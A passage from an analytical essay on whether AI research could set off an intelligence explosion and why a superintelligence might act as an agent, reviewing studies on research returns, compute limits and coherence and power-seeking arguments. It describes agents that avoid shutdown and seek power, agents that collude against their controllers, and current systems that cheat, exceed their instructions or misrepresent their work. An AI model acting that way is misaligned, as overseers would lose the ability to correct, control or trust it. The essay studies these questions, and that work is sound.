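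Compute is the obvious candidate. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data come from a period in which compute grew quickly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers or may work only on them. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that points the same way. In the first, most expensive stage of training, algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, a leap in algorithms would bring no large advance until more chips arrived. A more hopeful reading is that researchers looked for methods that suit large computers because they knew large computers were coming, and might have found others if they had needed to.

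Other weaknesses could bias the estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting the people who had published in a subfield, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped. They also measured how efficiently systems are trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently finished systems run. Most estimates leave out the improvements that developers make after the first stage of training, and including them would raise r. Cunningham and colleagues count both compute and labour as inputs to research, and they put the corresponding return at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

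### Chips, data and waiting time

A high r would not help much if research also needs something better software cannot supply. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined the most likely shortage, computing power for experiments. They used 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

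Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and many more AI researchers can make up for a fixed stock of chips by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the extra researchers end up waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to the same data, and one gave an elasticity above 1 while the other gave one below 1.

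| | Model 1: raw compute | Model 2: experiments near the size of the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Labour and compute are | strong substitutes | strong complements |
| Explosion through software alone | possible if returns are high enough | implausible |

The estimated elasticity of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the theory allows. At zero, more researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments. Software alone could then set off an explosion only if ideas became so much easier to find as the field advanced that a human team of fixed size would set one off too. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

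The data are too poor to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a change in the true ratio over the decade could distort both results. The second model is more sensitive to this problem, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company can run never changed. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary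 websites.

The practical question behind the statistics is how well small experiments predict results at full size. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. This advantage would not decide whether an intelligence explosion happens if it stayed fixed, but it might if AI researchers kept improving it. Chan and colleagues consider the question open. They note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, though such tests may reveal little about what works in ever larger systems.

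The supply of AI research labour would be enormous. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by that figure, Chan and colleagues estimate a workforce of twenty million, or between two million and two hundred million if they allow for a tenfold error either way. They assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. If the first model is right, this would be an unprecedented research force, but if the second is right, most of it would be waiting for computing time.

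Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. The same method may work for AI research, since an AI can change a training program and quickly test whether the change helped. It suits biology much less, because researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

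Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated a researcher choosing hypotheses to test in digital and physical settings. Greater intelligence improves the researcher's choices but does not shorten the tests. With perfect choices, the researcher finishes in 9.4 units of time in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one, where each test takes a hundred times as long. This gap follows mostly from the assumption about test times, and a real laboratory can run many tests at once. But the assumption is reasonable for much of physical science, so an explosion in AI research might take a while to reach medicine or manufacturing.

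There is hardly any direct evidence on the remaining two frictions. The first is that some research tasks may resist automation and delay everything else. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this bottleneck, but nobody knows which tasks would cause it. The second is that a large training run currently takes three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation of models can follow another. Developers could improve one model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, or find ways to reach the same ability with less training, but it is unclear how much time either would save.

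### How much AI speeds up its makers

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead", completing the work with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google says much the same about its coding and technical design.

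These are the companies' own claims about their products, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work. Even if the figures are right, they do not measure speed. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, by the author's arithmetic. To make it ten times as fast in this way, AI would have to take on 90 per cent of the work. This calculation leaves out the help AI gives with the rest, but also the time people spend checking what AI has done.

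Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Anthropic's staff estimated that their own productivity had risen roughly fourfold, according to the system card the company published for its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. An earlier study of experienced programmers found that the AI tools of early 2025 made them less productive. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, so the fourfold figure is probably too high.

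Cunningham and colleagues used such numbers to work out whether the loop already sustains its own acceleration. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Past data suggest that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. With a return to research of 1, that gain must at least double total research effort, or each round of the loop will be weaker than the last. The threshold is therefore about 15 per cent more research effort per point.

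Cunningham and colleagues then compared the threshold with actual productivity gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Meeting the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold rise in productivity over those 16 points. Even a fourfold rise would be a gain of only about 9 per cent a point, and the figures from METR's survey imply only 2 to 4 per cent a point. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is not under way.

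The conclusion is reasonable, but the margin is small. If the return to research were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent by the author's arithmetic, and Anthropic's fourfold figure would pass it. The two returns are based on different inputs, so the substitution is rough. But an engineer's gain overstates the gain in total research effort, because part of that effort is compute.

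An average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by Claude, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models. Chan and colleagues, who use the same analysis, judge that the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

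The quality of AI systems' research remains uneven. AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and an automated pipeline has written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference. Models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's own research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. Some systems also disobey instructions, cheat, or misrepresent what they have done.

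This pattern fits an acceleration in narrow skills better than one in everything at once. Cunningham and colleagues consider the narrow kind more likely in the near term, but say it could spread if, for instance, a narrow system found a way to learn from far fewer examples.

### "Exactly zero instances"

In late November 2025, El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years of research had produced "exactly zero instances" of the phenomenon Good described. According to the paper, no system had shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. Experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles, and human researchers had thought of every major new design.

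Taken literally, the claim still holds. None of the developments of 2026 is a system that keeps improving itself without people, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads at Anthropic. But El Louadi also classed recursive self-improvement in general as unobserved. If the term means that AI systems help design better AI systems, this was already doubtful when he wrote. Earlier in 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, had found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. A year later, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, and this broader claim was plainly out of date.

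His evidence of diminishing returns is also flawed. He compared the growth in annual spending on AI, from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with the fall in annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. His stronger point is that performance has followed smooth trends as compute has grown, with no sign of a break.

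The absence of an explosion so far is only weak evidence against a future one, because the models that predict an explosion do not predict it until AI has taken over most of the research. A reactor just below the critical point likewise has no runaway chain reaction. The smooth trends do rule out a threshold at the levels of capability AI has already passed, where some earlier writers expected one.

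### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement.

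There was much less agreement about an explosion. In sixteen of the interviews, participants expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Participants raised limits on compute in eleven interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough.

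It is hard to know whom to trust on this question. People inside the companies see the newest systems first, and one former company researcher said that earlier objections had turned out to be false. But believers are more likely to join such companies, which also have investors to impress. Academics have a different bias. One said that anyone who raises these ideas in a university risks looking like a crackpot.

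The sample cannot settle the question either. Of 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part, ten of them through personal recommendations and professional contacts. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort the participants' positions into categories. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view. They also predate most of the 2026 automation figures.

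Forecasts from around the same time are no closer together. In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of prediction, gave it 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress, but Clark sounds more confident of rapid progress.

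Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to an explosion through software alone and that it is consistent with the evidence, but that the gains so far have been too small to set one off. They reach this cautious judgement even though two of them, Clark and Pachocki, are building AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the gains by a separate calculation.

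Both groups want the same data from the companies, above all how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research. They suggest that companies could learn how far compute limits research by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

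## Why a superintelligence is expected to act as an agent

A sudden jump in capability would not by itself produce an agent. A program could predict the shape of any protein, or prove any provable statement, and stop once it had given the answer, without acting on it.

A chess program is an agent but not a worrying one, because its goal concerns only the board. People worry about an agent that would pursue goals in the wider world for months or years. The case for expecting such an agent rests partly on what customers will pay for and partly on a claim about rational consistency. A further argument, from instrumental convergence, assumes an agent and is meant to show that it would seek power with almost any goal.

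### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could and probably would be what he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes the proposal at length before arguing against it.

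As Karnofsky defined them, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then explains the result to its user, whereas an agent carries out the action. The post *Tools versus agents* imagines an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everybody young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, but a tool would display both, and its user would reject the first. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to deceive anybody, because its program doesn't instruct it to bring about a result in the world.

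The proposal relies on people to check the output. A plan to cure all diseases might run to thousands of pages, and a summary might leave out the one consequence its readers would care about. People also check less as they come to trust a system. Gwern's main objection, though, is that tools would lose to agents in competition.

The economic part of this objection uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its steps. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time spent on each decision in a trading system, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the supervisor. Supervisors can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, according to Gwern,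 players increasingly lost through human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Gwern also argues that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each question, and Gwern counts all these choices as actions. The essay also gives a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to talking, which makes it a tool.

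This proof shows less than it seems to because it assumes, as Gwern concedes, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it doesn't account for any damage the agent does while learning. The argument about intelligence also uses the word "action" too broadly. When a network chooses which part of an image to examine, the choice affects only its own calculation. A tool could make many such choices and still leave every decision about the outside world to people.

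The economic argument is stronger, although Amdahl's law also shows where it is weak. Having a person approve every trade slows a trading firm badly, but if a drug takes eight years to test, a doctor's week-long review of the plan adds almost no delay. Owners therefore have a strong reason to remove people from fast, repetitive decisions, but much less reason to remove them from slow, expensive ones.

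Gwern was right that companies would build agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell systems that take an instruction, use a computer and work for long stretches before reporting back. Turning a tool into an agent also proved easy. A language model can describe what to do next in a given situation, so it becomes an agent when a short program carries out each description and feeds the result back to the model. Karnofsky hoped programmers would leave out the step of acting, but users can add it themselves.

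However, customers want agents that do what they ask. A coding agent works on its user's task and normally stops when the task is done, though agents have sometimes gone beyond their instructions. Customer demand explains why operational autonomy is growing, but it gives no reason to expect agents to have aims that no customer wants. Such aims would have to come from another source, such as a failure of training.

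### Consistency and exploitation

Another argument applies to rational agents in general. Others can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent, and a sufficiently capable agent would not let that happen. It would therefore come to act as an expected utility maximiser, which gives every outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability and picks the action with the highest total.

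In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky describes a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. The seller then offers a free switch to onion and another back to mushroom, and the customer accepts both because each new topping is preferred to the last. The customer now has the original slice and one penny less, and the seller can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. In the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean uses three contracts to do the same to a job candidate and has made $60 by the time the candidate is back to the first contract.

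Few people have preferences this odd, but more ordinary inconsistency can also waste resources. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and would save three people, while a liver transplant costs $1 million and would save one. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down the machine could have saved two more people and kept $900,000 by doing the reverse. Apart from complications over options too large for the budget, an administrator who avoids all such waste has to choose as if each life had a consistent price, whether or not they ever think of one.

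Many writers on AI risk took it that theorems guarantee the general result. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the ones they cited and found none that did. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

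- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the alternative is Z in both cases.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

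The theorem does not involve exploitation. The complete class theorem concerns self-defeating strategies, where some other strategy would do better in certain circumstances and never do worse, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. "Dutch book" arguments show how a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from somebody with inconsistent beliefs, but they do not constrain preferences.

Thornley thinks completeness is the axiom that a capable agent might well violate. An agent violates it by lacking a preference between two things without being indifferent between them, which is possible even if the agent always picks one when it has to choose. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone exactly indifferent between the two would prefer the egg if a dollar were added to it. Someone who has no preference, and still has none after the dollar is added,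 has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no single scale of utility can represent their preferences.

A trader might try to exploit this gap with a money pump. The person trades the egg and a dollar for the album, then trades the album for the egg alone, and ends up a dollar poorer. But nothing in their preferences requires them to make the last trade. Nobody can exploit their gaps if they follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley also proves that this rule never requires them to act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming and they can plan ahead. Gustafsson has money pumps for the other three axioms, but these assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with gaps.

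Thornley is right about the theorems, but Yudkowsky's claim was looser. He described a family of results in which avoiding a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour goes with a particular kind of consistency. The pizza example shows that an agent with circular preferences has something to gain by changing them, but not that it will end up with a single utility function. This matters for safety because a designer might deliberately build an agent that has no preference between shutting down soon and running for longer. The exploitation argument gives no good reason to think that such an agent would develop a preference as it became more capable.

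The argument would fall short even if the theorems existed, because an agent can assign utility to anything. Karnofsky noted that one can fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, or to any other set of actions. A system that answers each question truthfully and then stops is consistent, because it maximises a utility function that gives a high score to truthful answers and ignores everything else.

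### Any goal, similar means

Suppose a superintelligence does have goals about the wider world, by design or by accident. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence could have making paperclips as its only goal. If this is true, nobody can assume that a machine will be kind because it is intelligent. The thesis does not imply that all goals are equally likely. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the thesis uses a narrower sense of "intelligence" than the argument for an intelligence explosion does.

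Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would try to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, and Bostrom wrote the standard statement of the idea in 2012. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and none after it was switched off. The argument applies to a machine that ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking, whether or not it has real wants.

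Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, both find two claims in Bostrom's statement. The first is that resources would be useful to the machine if it had them, and the second is that the machine would probably pursue them. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and probably fail. If a machine's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would just delay the delivery.

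A superintelligence would probably face few downsides in acquiring power, because a more capable agent can usually get the same resources in less time and with less risk of failure. Gallow objects that a downside is something the agent does not want, so this claim already assumes something about the agent's goals. That is true of downsides in general, but the objection seems too quick here, because most goals that anybody would give a machine make time and the risk of failure matter.

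### The shutdown example

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized the intuition. A simpler case shows the idea. An agent can go left, which leads to shutdown, or right, which leads to a junction where it can choose any one of three other end states and stay there permanently. We draw the rewards for all four end states, including shutdown, independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have zero probability. The agent knows the rewards and cares only about the long run.

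Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4. The agent therefore avoids shutdown with probability 3/4, by going to whichever state on the right is best. With n end states on the right, this probability is n/(n + 1), or about 99.9 per cent when n is 1,000. The agent does not need to fear death to behave this way, because shutdown is only one of many possible end states and is usually not the best.

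The theorem counts rearrangements of a reward function, so it does not require goals to be random. For example, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 10 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them. In the other 18, the best policy avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved that if one set of end states contains a copy of another, and the environment meets certain other conditions, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. They apply a version of this result to Pac-Man. If ghosts would kill the player for going left, that direction leads to one "game over" state, while thousands of other end states lie elsewhere. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's usual score.

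They define a state's power as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2, the average reward. A state from which the agent can pick the better of two such states has a power of 2/3. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states with more power.

The figure of 3/4 assumes that goals are drawn at random, with each end state equally likely to get the highest reward. Developers do not choose goals this way. They train systems on tasks that people want done, and they could try to train an agent to value shutting down when its operators ask. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. Counting rearrangements does not avoid the problem, because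 it shows which goals are more numerous, not which goals training is likely to produce.

The result also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we count shutdown in the morning, afternoon and evening as separate end states, each with its own reward, there are three on each side and the probability falls to 1/2. Counting shutdown only once is reasonable if the agent doesn't care when or how it happens, but an agent with random goals might care a great deal.

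A short-sighted agent that cares only about its next reward also behaves differently, because it compares just the first state on the left with the first on the right and is equally likely to choose either. The theorems concern optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas real systems make mistakes and see only part of the world. Avoiding shutdown also does not by itself harm anybody. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they have not proved it.

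### How much random goals imply

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, called Sia, has desires picked at random from all possible desires. Gallow then proves that if Sia makes only one decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. For example, if her only choice is whether to seize a power station or leave it alone, the odds are even.

This is consistent with the shutdown example, where the agent gets another choice after going right, so it compares one outcome with the best of three. Gallow finds the same bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Sia is also somewhat more likely to choose actions whose results are less uncertain, and in many decisions she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. In a simple case, she can keep her desires and choose later between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that makes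 her choose a. If she also cares whether her desires change, there are three possible outcomes, and keeping her desires lets her choose between two of them. Gallow calculates that she keeps them with probability 2/3.

None of these biases amounts to a drive for survival or power. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. She then has eleven possible plans, only one of which takes the safe option at once. If she is equally likely to adopt any of them, she will very probably pull the trigger at least once. Her preference for having more choices later may therefore lead to her death.

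Gallow also warns that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anybody says either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be unlikely to exterminate humanity.

This is a good reply to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome for a superintelligence with random goals. It is less reassuring about real systems, because nobody would build one with random goals. Companies and governments would train agents to earn money, win wars or finish research programmes. These goals take time and resources, and an agent will usually fail to achieve them if somebody switches it off halfway. Instrumental convergence may therefore hold more strongly for the goals people would choose than for goals in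 general, except for small, short tasks such as fetching milk. Gallow concludes that the danger depends on what desires future systems are likely to have, and that finding out will take empirical work.

Other philosophers have questioned the reasoning from goals to means. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promoting a goal is, and that neither of the two kinds he considers supports the dangerous version. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. According to the paper, an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to its goal, because it no longer has that goal. That may be right about what counts as irrational, but an agent that compares possible futures by its present goal will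 give a low score to those in which it stops working for that goal, and will tend to avoid them.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AIs might want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. They compare AIs to states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor because they may care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states also hold back for fear of retaliation. If a superintelligence had a decisive strategic advantage, only a modest concern for human welfare would hold it back.

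### Superintelligence without a single agent

Much of this reasoning assumes a single system with a single set of goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, traces that assumption to an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposes an alternative called comprehensive AI services, in which AI reaches superhuman ability as a growing collection of systems that perform particular tasks, such as designing a chip or checking another system's work. AI research would be one of those tasks, so the collection could improve rapidly even if no system in it rewrites itself or has long-term goals. People would decide which services to use and for what purpose.

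Drexler's account separates an intelligence explosion from the machine that designs its own successor, though the older literature tended to treat them as one thing. Its main weakness is that somebody can build an agent just by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. Companies have a reason to do this because, as Gwern points out, human supervisors are slow. AI has also become more general than Drexler's account suggests, since companies now use the same large model for code, contracts and planning. But people still mostly give these models separate jobs with clear limits, much as Drexler expected.

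In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a general but non-agentic AI, which would try to understand the world without trying to change it. This "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain its observations and use them to answer questions, with an explicit measure of its uncertainty at both stages. They suggest it could also act as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

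The guardrail partly answers the economic objection to tools, because companies could keep their agents and an automatic check would take much less time than a human one. However, the checking system has to understand an agent's plans well enough to recognise a danger, so it may need to be about as capable as the agent. Anyone with full access to the checking system could also use it to run their own agent.

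Answers can also change the world, as when drivers who follow Google Maps alter the traffic it predicts. Bostrom worried that a system whose goal is to answer questions might change the world to make the questions easier, for instance by making events more predictable. A Scientist AI is meant to have no such goal, but its developers would have to verify this in a system that understands the world better than they do.

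Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think of superintelligence as a society. They write that "the intelligence explosion is already here" and find it in the debates inside reasoning models, in teams of people and AI, and in groups of collaborating agents. They care less about whether intelligence will become radically more powerful than about whether people will build social institutions to match.

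The claim that an intelligence explosion is already here is premature if it refers to the speed of AI progress, since the gains in research productivity have so far been too small. The view behind this claim is more useful for thinking about who would hold power. Many agents with different owners and goals might check one another, making it harder for any of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But each could still resist shutdown or seek resources for the same reasons a single agent would, and several might find it useful to cooperate against the people trying to control them.

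## The objection that software wants nothing

Writers who expect a superintelligence to act as an agent describe it as having goals, preferences and reasons to avoid shutdown. The philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) held that no computer literally has any of these, and that the fear of a machine takeover therefore rests on a mistake. He argued this in "What Your Computer Can't Know" (The New York Review of Books, 9 October 2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

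### From calculators to motives

Searle began by distinguishing things that exist whatever anybody thinks from things that exist only because of people's attitudes. *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) explains that mountains and molecules are "observer-independent", while money and marriage are "observer-relative". A banknote is printed paper that counts as money only because people treat it as money.

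Searle put machine computation in the same group as money. When a person adds 2 and 2, the adding really happens in that person's mind. When a pocket calculator does the same sum, its circuits pass from one electrical state to another. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes him calling these changes "just electrical sequences" unless a conscious being can interpret them as computation.

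A program manipulates symbols according to formal rules, or syntax, and Searle next argued that syntax alone never produces meaning. His best-known argument for this is the Chinese room, from 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass out correct answers. They may think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing the man lacks.

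Beliefs and desires have to be about something, as a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Searle concluded that if a machine's symbols mean nothing to it, it has no beliefs or desires and therefore no motives. He applied this to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes him on the match. Searle argued that Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing chess and that a knight was threatening his queen, but that Deep Blue was conscious of nothing and so did not literally play chess.

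Searle thought a superintelligence could not have real motives, malicious or otherwise, without consciousness. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He found it easy to imagine people programming robots to kill every human in sight, but denied that the robots could set out to do so for reasons of their own. He allowed that an artificial brain might produce consciousness if it duplicated the brain's causal powers, just as an artificial heart pumps blood without muscle tissue, but he thought a computer simulation does not duplicate those powers.

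The step about observers is the easiest to resist. People decide what to call a calculator's states, but they don't decide how one state leads to the next. In a letter that The New York Review of Books printed with Searle's answer, Floridi compared computation to food. Whether something is food depends on the eater as well as the substance, yet sand is never food. Similarly, a physical process can serve as addition only if its result varies with its inputs in the right way. According to Preston, Searle accepted that such causal conditions might tighten the definition of computation, but thought they missed the deeper problem, which is that something is a symbol only if somebody interprets it as one. He may be right about symbols, but when circuits control a ship's rudder, the rudder moves whether or not anybody interprets their states as numbers.

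The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument is about understanding and does not directly support his later conclusion about consciousness. A robot might conceivably have the consciousness and desires of a dog without understanding any language. Other critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and symbols understands Chinese even though the man does not. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years, but the case that a superintelligence could be dangerous does not depend on who is right.

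### Danger without motives

Alan Turing had described something like the Chinese room in 1948. He wrote a chess program for a "paper machine", a set of instructions that a person could carry out by hand. The person need not know how to play, or even that the symbols are chess moves. On Searle's view nobody in the room is playing chess, but an opponent outside it will still lose if the instructions are good enough.

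Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, also argued that the danger lies in a machine's behaviour. Searle had conceded that only behaviour matters when a computer flies planes, drives cars or wins at chess, but he thought a takeover was different because it would involve malice. Bostrom's argument does not involve malice, as the paperclip example shows. Searle's review does not mention that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence was, as MIRI notes, "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning felt experience. It also omits a footnote in which Bostrom disagreed with Searle about whether machines could have thoughts that were truly about something, but added that the question seemed irrelevant to his book.

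The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained how a system with no ill will could still do great harm. If its objective depends on only some of the quantities it controls, maximising that objective will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a program divides ten units of river water between a factory and a town, and its only objective is factory output, which rises with every unit the factory receives. The best plan is then to give the factory all ten units and the town none. The program has no attitude towards the town, which does not appear in its objective.

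MIRI's reply also cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when its faulty code made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes. The case is good evidence that software can do damage without motives, but weak evidence about a takeover, because the program was not steering towards the loss. A takeover would require software that keeps moving towards an outcome while people try to prevent it.

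### The intentional stance and the guided missile

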